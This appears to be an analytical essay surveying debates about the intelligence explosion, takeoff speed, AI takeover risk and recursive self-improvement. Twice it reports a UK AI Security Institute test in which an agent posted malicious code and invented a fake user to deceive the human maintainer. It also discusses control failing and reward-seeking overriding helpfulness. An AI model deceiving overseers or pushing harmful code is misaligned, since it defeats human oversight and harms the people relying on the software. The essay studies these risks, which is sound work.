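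He expects control to fail because training rewards an AI for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people. As the systems become more capable, they find ways to get the score without doing what the developers wanted. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his example, a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to a software project. When the human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented another user to make the request look reasonable. The case is good evidence that an AI will deceive people to complete a task, but much weaker evidence about takeover, which would require an AI to keep deceiving people successfully while they tried to stop it.

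Christiano expects better grading of AI's work to help for the next few generations of models. But Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves during the intelligence explosion.

Christiano's proposal concerns security as much as alignment. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to use part of its lead to work on safety, but it can do that only if nobody steals its work. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which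 could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share this view. But if superintelligence might arrive within a year, a company that waits for clearer signs of danger before it starts on security could easily finish too late.

These probabilities are one expert's judgement and don't come from a model or past record. He was swayed partly by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, which are evidence about AI's ability rather than about control. Ege Erdil, who is more doubtful of an early explosion, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed in their debate about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Christiano's conclusion requires both a fast explosion and AI whose good behaviour does not last through it. Someone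 who doubts either will give a lower probability, though even a few percent would be an extraordinary risk for companies to impose on everyone else.

### What to leave to a superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, that people should work on alignment and leave other problems for later because everything depends on keeping control. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make those problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them.

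They agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, extra effort to find drugs by hand matters only until then. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences, because both will probably arrive late in the explosion. In other cases waiting is a mistake, either because the problem arrives before an AI that can solve it or because the chance to solve it disappears first.

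Their clearest example of a problem that arises early is people seizing power. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a company or a country. This is surely easier than a takeover by AI alone, since the group starts with some power and wants the AI's help. No one could rely on a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because the same group would control it. AI might also disrupt public reasoning before anyone could use AI to repair the damage.

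Alignment looks like another such problem. Patel describes the hope that developers could hand it to AI systems during the explosion. They would need systems clever enough to solve it and still trustworthy enough for people to believe the answer. Such systems might exist for a time, but nobody can be sure that they would exist for long enough.

Opportunities can disappear early for several reasons:

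- **Precedents last.** Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how large their drone armies become. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- **Institutions are slow.** Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily speed that up much. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so the people in charge during an explosion may well be those who were in charge when it began.
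- **Nobody yet knows who will win.** The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has won, it has no incentive to sign.

The last of these rests on the claim that countries would rather have a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources than a 20 percent chance of all of them. This is true only if extra resources become less valuable as a country gains more. Suppose value grows with the square root of a country's share, so that four times as much is worth twice as much. If having everything is worth 1, a guaranteed 20 percent is worth about 0.45, and a 20 percent chance of everything is worth 0.2. A government that valued resources in strict proportion to their amount would be indifferent between the two.

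Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. On the same square-root scale, half of everything is worth about 71 percent as much as all of it, so two rivals who each felt 80 percent sure of winning would both refuse an equal split. Any deal would depend on the eventual winner keeping its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard to guarantee, though they think AI might help.

Early work can also affect what help a superintelligence gives and who receives it. Governments can change purchasing rules that keep officials from using the best models. Developers can decide in advance what an AI should do if it is told to obey both the US president and the Constitution, and the two conflict.

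MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a "trigger point", for example when AI has automated half of the labour of machine-learning researchers, so that a run of modest advances doesn't hide the start of an explosion. This would give a definite date to the start of the explosion, which Mowshowitz describes as blurred, provided that people could agree on how to measure the labour. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

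Christiano wants companies to stop improving algorithms, but one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestions is to improve them now. This is meant to start the explosion earlier and slow its fastest phase by leaving less improvement for AI to find later. The case for this was stronger in March 2025, when people did more of the research and an early start might have led to years of slower change. Now that AI does a growing share of the work, faster algorithmic progress could also speed up the systems doing the research, and thieves could take the results.

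## The view that progress speeds up with no line to cross

Some researchers expect AI-driven change to accelerate well before superintelligence, with no single decisive moment. They expect AI to change the world as much as people who treat the intelligence explosion as an event do, but those people usually picture a fairly ordinary world until shortly before it, whether they expect it to produce a winner or to end human control.

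### Christiano's argument that a weaker version comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) sets out the standard argument for this view. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build an AI slightly less capable than a superintelligence before anybody builds a superintelligence. This weaker AI would already transform the world, because it would make the economy grow almost as fast as a superintelligence would and give its owners almost as much military power. An even weaker AI would come before it, and so on back to the AI of the present. The first developer to build a superintelligence would therefore gain only a small advantage over rivals who have the system just before it.

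The argument depends on a slightly worse system being only slightly less useful. This is true of many technologies, but not of a bridge, which carries no traffic until it reaches the far bank. Human evolution may be another exception, since people developed science and cities with brains only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for skill at science or technology, so there was no pressure toward good intermediate versions. AI developers do aim at useful abilities, and they can sell every intermediate version.

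He also turned the view into a testable forecast, that world output will double over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At the recent growth rate of about 3 percent a year, output takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, which the world economy has never had. If Christiano is right, people will be able to see for several years that something extraordinary is happening.

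A "slow" takeoff in this sense can still be very fast. Suppose growth is 3 percent in the first year and the rate then doubles every year, to 6 percent, 12 percent and so on. Output more than doubles from the second year to the fifth, then grows by 96 percent in the sixth. This just passes the test for a slow takeoff, yet it takes only five years to get from ordinary growth to output that nearly doubles in a year.

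Christiano cared about the distinction because it affects the circumstances in which people will have to deal with powerful AI. He imagined a world already in upheaval, and thought others were imagining a world like that of 2018, except that one developer was about to gain a decisive advantage. But he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of his debate with Yudkowsky in late 2021.

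### Yudkowsky's reply that a smooth curve can overtake society

Yudkowsky replied that progress can look smooth on the right graph and still take society by surprise, partly because people may find the right graph only afterwards. The summary of the debate gives the example of an AI whose IQ, which people can measure only roughly, triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark. The same tripling from 66 to 200 changes everything in society.

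Weaker versions still come first in this example, but an AI with an IQ of 66 barely changes the economy. The two men therefore disagreed about how much economic value an AI has before it reaches the human level. Today's AI gives Christiano some support, since companies earn billions of dollars from systems well short of superintelligence. But world output has not come close to doubling in four years, so his forecast remains untested.

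Overall progress can also be smooth because it averages many sudden jumps. *我们距离RSI还有多远* (张, 2026) describes a podcast discussion with Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten. He says a model's success rate on a single task can leap from 0.5 percent to 90 percent during training, while the average over dozens of tasks rises steadily. The average is probably what matters for the economy, which depends on a huge number of tasks. But a leap on one dangerous task, such as breaking into computer systems, could matter by itself.

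Economic output is also a poor measure of power. An AI might become able to overthrow a government before its ordinary work showed up in economic statistics. Christiano now takes this possibility seriously. He told Patel that people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. In that case, the point of no return could come before output had doubled in four years.

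In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson proposed a measure that does not depend on economic statistics. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This counts what AI could do, even if nobody yet uses it. Davidson's central estimate was about three years, with AI far beyond human ability within another year. That would be gradual in Christiano's sense but would still leave little time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

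### Altman's smooth curve

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave an optimistic version of the view. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He said that scientists were already telling him AI made them two or three times as productive, and that AI tools would help people build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that it was different from an AI rewriting its own code without human help. He predicted that people would get used to each new wonder and then start to expect it. Progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", he wrote, but it is one smooth curve.

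Exponential growth speeds up without passing any special point. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in any ten years, so a chart of the coming decade has the same shape whenever the decade begins. The line seems to bend upwards at a particular date only because of the scale chosen for the chart.

But Altman also expects the doubling time to shrink. He imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month, and robots building more robots and the factories that make chips. Growth would then be faster than exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such growth need not ever become infinite. The curve can be smooth while each decade brings far more change than the one before, so gradual change in the past is weak evidence that future change will be gradual.

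Altman expects the experience to be "impressive but manageable" because people adapted to the industrial revolution and to the AI progress of 2020 to 2025. But industrialisation took generations, and a decade of progress in a month would leave far less time to adapt. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was clearly the opposite. Even in Altman's own plan, a gentle outcome depends on first solving the alignment problem, which nobody yet knows how to do.

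The next step in Altman's plan is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any person, company or country. He presents this as something people must choose to do, which suggests that a smooth curve would not guarantee it. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence. That remark makes superintelligence sound more like a destination than his essay did.

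### Lambert's frictions

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, also sees AI becoming central to AI development, but he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that an intelligence explosion requires that models can keep improving models, that each round brings larger gains than the last, and that the loop never loses efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

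Much of the friction arises because AI can automate only a narrow range of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a lower error does not always make a model more useful, and a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at other things. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people were very excited about AutoML, a set of methods for automating the design of models, but it never changed his job.

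Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and people still have to supervise them. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them every day. Lambert illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If *N* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job, and a single worker has to do the rest, the job goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*). The formula gives these results for two values of *p*:

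| Number of agents | Speed-up if they can share 90% of the work | Speed-up if they can share 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 times | 3.9 times |
| 40 | 8.2 times | 28.8 times |
| 400 | 9.8 times | 80.2 times |
| 10,000 | 10.0 times | 99.0 times |

If agents can share 90 percent of the work, the ten-thousandth agent adds almost nothing. But if they can share 99 percent, the limit on the speedup rises tenfold, and it would rise further if AI also did the remaining work faster than people do. Lambert's case therefore depends on AI continuing to need the best researchers' intuition. Patel argued from mathematics that persistence and broad knowledge can replace much of that intuition.

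Lambert adds that company leaders will keep deciding which projects get computing power. He considers this a smaller obstacle, though he doubts they would hand billions of dollars' worth of computing to AI systems working entirely alone. He also borrows the "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who held that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak support, because total invention can keep growing while invention per person falls, and AI would greatly increase the number of inventors.

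An early test of Lambert's forecast came in November. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. One doubling of the pace is compatible with Lambert's view, since he had expected 2026 to "feel like a huge step", but several more in quick succession would not be.

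### Ball's two kinds of acceleration

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball called the automation of AI research probably the most important development of the coming year in AI. He did not expect it to happen in one recognisable event, and he thought nearly all of it would take place inside companies, out of public view.

He compared the public to a bystander who sees one Bugatti pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference is enormous to anyone in the car, but the bystander just sees two very fast cars. AI research could speed up dramatically in the same way while most people noticed nothing new, and commentators might even conclude that automation had failed. The speedup might instead produce something plainly new, as if the second car had taught itself to fly, and then everybody would notice.

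Ball did not know which to expect, and he used algorithmic efficiency to show how wide the range is. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level of ability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that human researchers improve it about fourfold a year. If automation gave a company ten times as many researchers and progress rose in proportion, the annual gain would be fortyfold. If people had already been finding most of the practical improvements, the gain might be only eightfold, or 4.8-fold. Even at 4.8-fold a year, the total gain over three years would be about 1.7 times that of the fourfold rate.

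A week later, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball described his cautious case in terms of product releases. New models had once arrived every six to nine months, then every three or four after developers learned to train models to reason. With automated research, they might arrive every month or two. In his most dramatic case, superintelligence would arrive within a few months to a couple of years after automated research began in earnest. Ball considered both cases possible and something in between most likely.

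He thought policymakers should respond to the uncertainty itself, and proposed that independent experts check AI companies' safety claims, much as auditors check company accounts. These checks would be especially useful if no public event marked the change, because only people with access to the companies could tell how far it had gone.

### Erdil's doubts about software alone

In the November debate with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that extreme superintelligence was unlikely to come soon. He said the main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity", which is much like Forethought's software explosion. The feedback would have to continue through many orders of magnitude without more computing power or much new real-world data, and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20 percent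 because he did not think the evidence justified more.

Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research during 2027. He expected AI's current weaknesses, such as needing vast amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that. If Erdil is right, progress will depend more on new chips, data centres and real-world data. These take time to accumulate, and several companies can acquire them at once, so one developer is less likely to suddenly pull far ahead.

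Even Erdil forecasts rapid progress. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that can do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed. He has also moved his dates much earlier. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI to take another three decades. His median date for full automation is now 2040, though the two milestones may not be identical.

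### Whether it has already started

If progress is continuous, there is no sharp answer to whether the intelligence explosion has started. Altman said in June 2025 that the takeoff had begun. In February 2026, Ball wrote that automated AI research was in some sense already happening. In a comment on Ball's second essay, Kokotajlo denied that the explosion was under way. He thought the overall speed-up from AI was probably less than 50 percent and expected the explosion to begin at around full automation. By November his group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would start in 2027 (jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*).

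Altman and Kokotajlo could agree on how much AI speeds up research and still give different starting dates, because Altman counts the early acceleration and Kokotajlo counts only the steep part. The lack of an agreed date doesn't make the change less real, just as it doesn't for industrialisation.

A change can be important even if its boundary is vague. Altman, who describes progress as a smooth curve, expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether such an explosion is near, and he doubts that this is the right discussion. AI could put people out of work or help criminals whether or not anyone can say that an explosion has begun.

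A vague boundary can still serve as a finishing line if the transition is short compared with the gap between competitors. If research became ten times faster within weeks of full automation, observers might disagree about the day but agree on the month, which would be precise enough. If the transition takes three years and the leading companies are three months apart, however, there may be no fact about which of them got there first.

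On this view, the first condition for a finishing line therefore fails, because there is no threshold for people to locate in time. No single crossing can end the contest, though it might still end gradually. The leader could also still gain a lasting prize. Christiano's argument makes this less likely, since rivals would have systems almost as good, but smooth progress can be fast enough to turn a lead of a few months into an enormous difference in ability.

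A government that waits for an unmistakable start may never see one. Lawmakers deal with other gradual changes by choosing a line, as when they set the age of adulthood at eighteen even though people mature over years. The trigger point that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose could similarly mark when to act, even though the first company to reach it might gain only advantages that its rivals could match a few months later.

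## The view that the concept is unsound

People who expect smooth acceleration still expect AI to build better AI and change the world profoundly. Other critics doubt that the intelligence explosion is worth planning around at all, for different reasons. An idea can be incoherent, like the largest whole number, so that no discovery could make it true. It can be coherent but unsupported, like the claim that there is life on Mars, though one good sample could provide the evidence. Or it can be irrelevant to the decision at hand. Meteorologists call a storm a hurricane once its winds reach 74 miles per hour, but someone who lives beside a river mostly needs to know how much rain is coming.

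The criticisms also apply to different claims. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three predictions that believers usually make together: AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed it up, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. A critic can accept that AI is heading toward each of these outcomes but reject the predicted speed. For example, an argument that the economy will adopt AI slowly does not affect the prediction about AI research.

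### Thorstad's five objections to the growth assumption

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that AI's intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above that of people.

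Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even doubling every two years takes 20 years. Most defenders therefore assume faster growth, and they need that growth to last. As a warning, Thorstad cites a 1960 model that implied the world's population would become infinite by 2026. In 2026, the population is a little over eight billion and its growth is slowing.

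Thorstad softened his conclusion before publication, calling the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 draft but "undersupported" in the final version. In the published paper, he puts the burden of proof on proponents and gives five reasons why it is heavy.

His first reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means improbable at the outset, and the claim he has in mind is that growth will continue until machines are as far above people as people are above mice. An explosion in the weaker sense, in which years of progress take months, requires much less growth and therefore much less evidence. Some of that evidence now exists. In November 2025, El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. A year later, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic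 had doubled, mostly because of help from AI. El Louadi is still right that nobody has demonstrated sustained improvement without people, and one doubling is weak evidence about growth over many orders of magnitude. But the mechanism is no longer purely hypothetical, which weakens the objection.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers doubled hardware capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, so they had to increase their research effort enormously.

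The chip figures are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they look. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each one took only about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. If every doubling of AI's ability also doubled the useful research that AI could do, the added research would easily make up for the added difficulty. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky therefore treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue. Thorstad's examples show that research gets harder, but not that the difficulty grows faster than AI can add researchers.

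Later evidence is mixed. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more, which supports Thorstad. AI's results in mathematics count against his further claim that depletion is "a feature of problems, not agents". Patel attributes those results partly to easy discoveries that people had missed. AI may therefore still find many easy discoveries where people see none left, though it too will eventually run out of them.

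The third reason is bottlenecks, which also underlie Lambert's doubts about large teams of agents. If a tenth of the work can't go faster, the whole can speed up at most tenfold. Thorstad suggests that some software may already be close to the best achievable performance, and that better hardware has to wait for mines, factories and power stations. The hardware point still holds, but the software point looks weaker, since Amodei estimates that researchers still make training about four times as efficient every year. A tenfold limit also would not rule out an explosion in the weaker sense, because it would allow a decade of progress in a year.

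His fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. All growth must end somewhere, but this objection works only if the end comes early. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on far less power than a data centre uses. Shortages are a stronger form of the objection. A lack of electricity has recently limited the construction of American data centres, as Aschenbrenner predicted. But a power shortage would slow an intelligence explosion driven by software less than one that depended on new hardware.

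The last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

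This objection depends heavily on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means about a hundred to one. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. El Louadi's evidence has a related problem, because scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cannot exceed 100 percent. He points out that annual gains on the test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research and development rose nearly fivefold, but the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks. Because there is no agreed measure of intelligence, later evidence has not strengthened or weakened the objection much.

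Thorstad is more convincing when he examines the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person covers only the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed nothing like a computer. Bostrom assumed that hardware and software had kept doubling in capacity with roughly constant effort, and inferred that AI gets easier to improve as it advances. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity contradicts that assumption for hardware. Neither argument makes sustained growth likely, though their failure doesn't rule it out. The case for an explosion now relies much more on measurements made since Thorstad wrote.

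### Whether general AI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from a different idea, AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in May 2025, they contrast it with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders knew at once that they had succeeded, and their success soon changed the balance of power between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither will be true of AGI.

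They cited the reception of o3, a model that OpenAI had just released, as evidence that nobody will recognise the moment. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. They argued that better definitions won't settle such disputes. A definition based on economic impact describes the world as much as the AI. For example, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. A definition based on how a system works inside is hard to test, and one based on exam scores encourages developers to train for the exam.

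They also expect the effects to come slowly. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread, because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments had to adapt the law. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3 percent, and it was remarkable because it lasted for decades. A company's announcement that it has built AGI would therefore give businesses and policymakers no reason to change their plans.

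They also don't think people must lose control once AI reaches some level of ability. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI, from power, which depends on what people let it do. A system may write excellent code without having permission to run it on anyone else's computer. The distinction is useful, but it assumes AI stays within its permissions. In the UK test that Christiano described, an agent invented a second user to get malicious code accepted, an attempt to gain influence nobody had given it.

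The argument about slow adoption applies least to AI companies. A hospital has to buy a new system, test it on its own records, train its staff and satisfy a regulator. An AI developer can give a new model to its researchers as soon as training ends, and they already know how to work with it. Anthropic reports that handing more of its AI development to AI is speeding up its work. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball forecast that automation would expand each leading developer's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. If that happens, AI could improve enormously before most hospitals have adopted the previous version.

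Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They allow that recursive self-improvement might bring unbounded speedups and some sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for it. But they argue that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, since either it or self-improvement could arrive without the other. Slow adoption still matters to anyone who expects the leader to gain a lasting advantage. A developer with a brilliant model in its data centre must still turn it into money or military strength, which usually requires customers, factories or an army.

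In September 2026 Narayanan extended these doubts to the companies' own research, in response to an Anthropic chart of how far it had automated its tasks. He pointed to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern, with AI taking over every task that people can specify and people doing the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to define and will limit the pace. METR's estimate, published two months later, suggests a larger effect on AI research than this comparison does, although a doubling of the pace is hardly a sudden break.

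Narayanan does accept one threshold as important, the point at which AI runs the whole research process with no human involvement. He thinks people could then lose the oversight that keeps them in control, and he considers this threshold a more important and practical target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used in training. It may be no easier to date than AGI, though. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. The company also says, in a statement that Narayanan quotes, that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening. Both can be true, and a rival or a regulator would still have to decide at what stage between early signs and full autonomy to react.

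### The "self" in self-improvement

Pickering (2026) argues in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* that what people call self-improvement in AI is AI-assisted development. Models write code, generate training data and rank one another's answers, but people choose the objectives and decide which data to keep. In Pickering's view, this gives no reason to expect AI to improve itself without people.

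Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. His argument is harder to answer because it would still apply if people were no longer involved. Teams of agents today are usually many copies of a model with the same training. He compares them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the sound builds into a howl. A loop needs a source of variety to keep improving.

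It also needs a way to tell better from worse. Many recent gains in mathematics and programming came from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Salvaggio doubts that automatic checks can replace human judgement elsewhere in research. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not use feedback well and persisted with approaches that had obviously failed.

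The reply is that a feedback loop doesn't need a well-defined self. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, repeats an example from the technology writer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design faster chips, and those chips go into the computers that help design the next generation. The whole arrangement of people, software and chips improves. Naam used the example to point out that this loop has run for decades without an explosion, which is a reason to ask how much each part contributes and which part is slowest.

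Where an analyst draws the boundary of the system affects the forecast. If the boundary includes only a model, nearly everything that improves the model comes from outside. If it includes a whole AI company, the researchers and most of the data are inside, but the chips still come from suppliers, who cannot double their output because the company's software got better. Someone who sees rapid progress in the company and credits it to the model will overestimate how well the model would do without the rest of the company. METR's question about self-sustaining acceleration avoids this mistake because it holds the outside supplies fixed. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson treats the boundary as a practical safety matter, asking how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

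Salvaggio's microphone picks up only the loudspeaker, whereas AI research also gets results from experiments. A failed training run gives new information even to the system that designed it. There is still a real risk that AI systems will recycle their own output without making progress, but the size of that risk is an empirical question. The experiment with unpublished papers is good evidence of a weakness in current agents. Narayanan, who helped run research of this kind, leaves such weaknesses out of his argument because developers might overcome them soon.

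### Whether the explosion is the wrong thing to argue about

The economics writer Noah Smith suggests that the intelligence explosion may be the wrong way to frame discussions of AI safety. In September 2026 he published Naam's argument that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that progress was not yet accelerating. By November he had grown sceptical of the debate itself, including the question of whether developers should slow down or pause to prevent an explosion.

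There is a strong case for no longer treating the intelligence explosion as AI's finishing line, whether or not it will happen. Many dangers depend on what an AI can do and who can use it, regardless of how long it took to build. A model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus would need safeguards even if all progress stopped the next day. When a debate treats everything as dependent on the explosion, people who doubt it may wrongly conclude that they have little to worry about.

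El Louadi goes further and calls the fear of superintelligence an ideological distraction from the concentration of data and computing power in a few companies. That may be a fair complaint about public attention, but it is not evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. A government can also regulate monopolies while preparing for an explosion.

The best reply to the charge of irrelevance is that the speed of AI progress determines which safeguards can work. Suppose independent testers need three months to examine a new model. If developers release one every six months, the testers can finish before the next arrives. If AI-driven research produces one every month, the results will always describe a model three generations old. Testing that was adequate at the slower pace would then be nearly useless, even if each model were no more dangerous.

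Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, but he thinks it matters a great deal whether one will. Without an explosion, he argues, rival projects have time to compete and people have time to learn and react, so it is harder to argue that a single AI would take over the world. If the danger is also far away, later generations may be better able to deal with it because they will have more knowledge and money. Someone who accepts those arguments needs to know whether an explosion is likely before deciding how much to spend on preventing a takeover now.

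### Incoherent, unsupported or irrelevant

Of these criticisms, only the one about the "self" comes close to showing that the concept is incoherent, and it applies to how some people talk about self-improvement rather than to the idea itself. A commentator who counts AI-written code as self-improvement, and then concludes that the process no longer needs people, has used the word in two senses. Defining an intelligence explosion as years of progress made in months avoids this confusion. AGI is a vague concept, but vague concepts can be coherent, as adulthood is.

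Thorstad shows that the evidence for an intelligence explosion is weak. His criticism was strongest against the arguments made in 2010 and 2014, and new measurements can strengthen or weaken it. They can also strengthen or weaken Salvaggio's prediction that loops of similar agents will stop making progress, and Narayanan's that people will remain the bottleneck. A planner who agrees with all three still has reason to keep checking the evidence, especially if being wrong would leave only months to respond.

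Whether the concept is irrelevant depends on who is making the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that a hospital can ignore an announcement of AGI and wait to see which products work. Smith's doubt is strongest for people working on existing dangers, such as fraud or cyberattacks, who do not need to wait for the debate to end. The concept is relevant to an AI company deciding how soon to protect its algorithms from theft, because the company could have years to do so or only a few months.

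## Whether the mathematics of self-improvement picks out a point in time

Some equations for growth contain a date on which a quantity becomes infinite. If self-improving AI followed one of them, anyone with good enough data could calculate the date in advance, and the first condition for a finishing line would hold. Thorstad cites a population model of this kind as a warning. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found a curve that matched almost 2,000 years of population estimates and went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, which was last month. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The curve stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, but for 2020 it gave about 27 billion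 people, when the actual number was under eight billion.

Von Foerster thought social, biological or ecological limits would keep the population from becoming infinite, as Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Hardly anyone expects infinitely capable AI either. Anders Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings of "singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and found few people, if any, who thought progress could literally become infinite. He compared the infinities in growth models to those in theories of gravity, which show physicists where a theory stops applying. A model can be right for decades before it reaches that point, so the infinity might still indicate roughly when something has to change.

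In an August 2026 paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, Ord examines the conditions under which AI's growth would have such a date.

### How feedback can produce a date

Let *A* be a measure of AI's ability. Ord starts with an equation that economists often use:

amount *A* gains per year = *k* × *A*ʳ

The constant *k* sets the pace, and *r* sets how strongly ability affects its own growth. If *r* is 0, ability has no effect on growth, and *A* gains the same amount every year. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. A system that is twice as able improves twice as fast, but it also has twice as far to go before it doubles again, so every doubling takes the same time.

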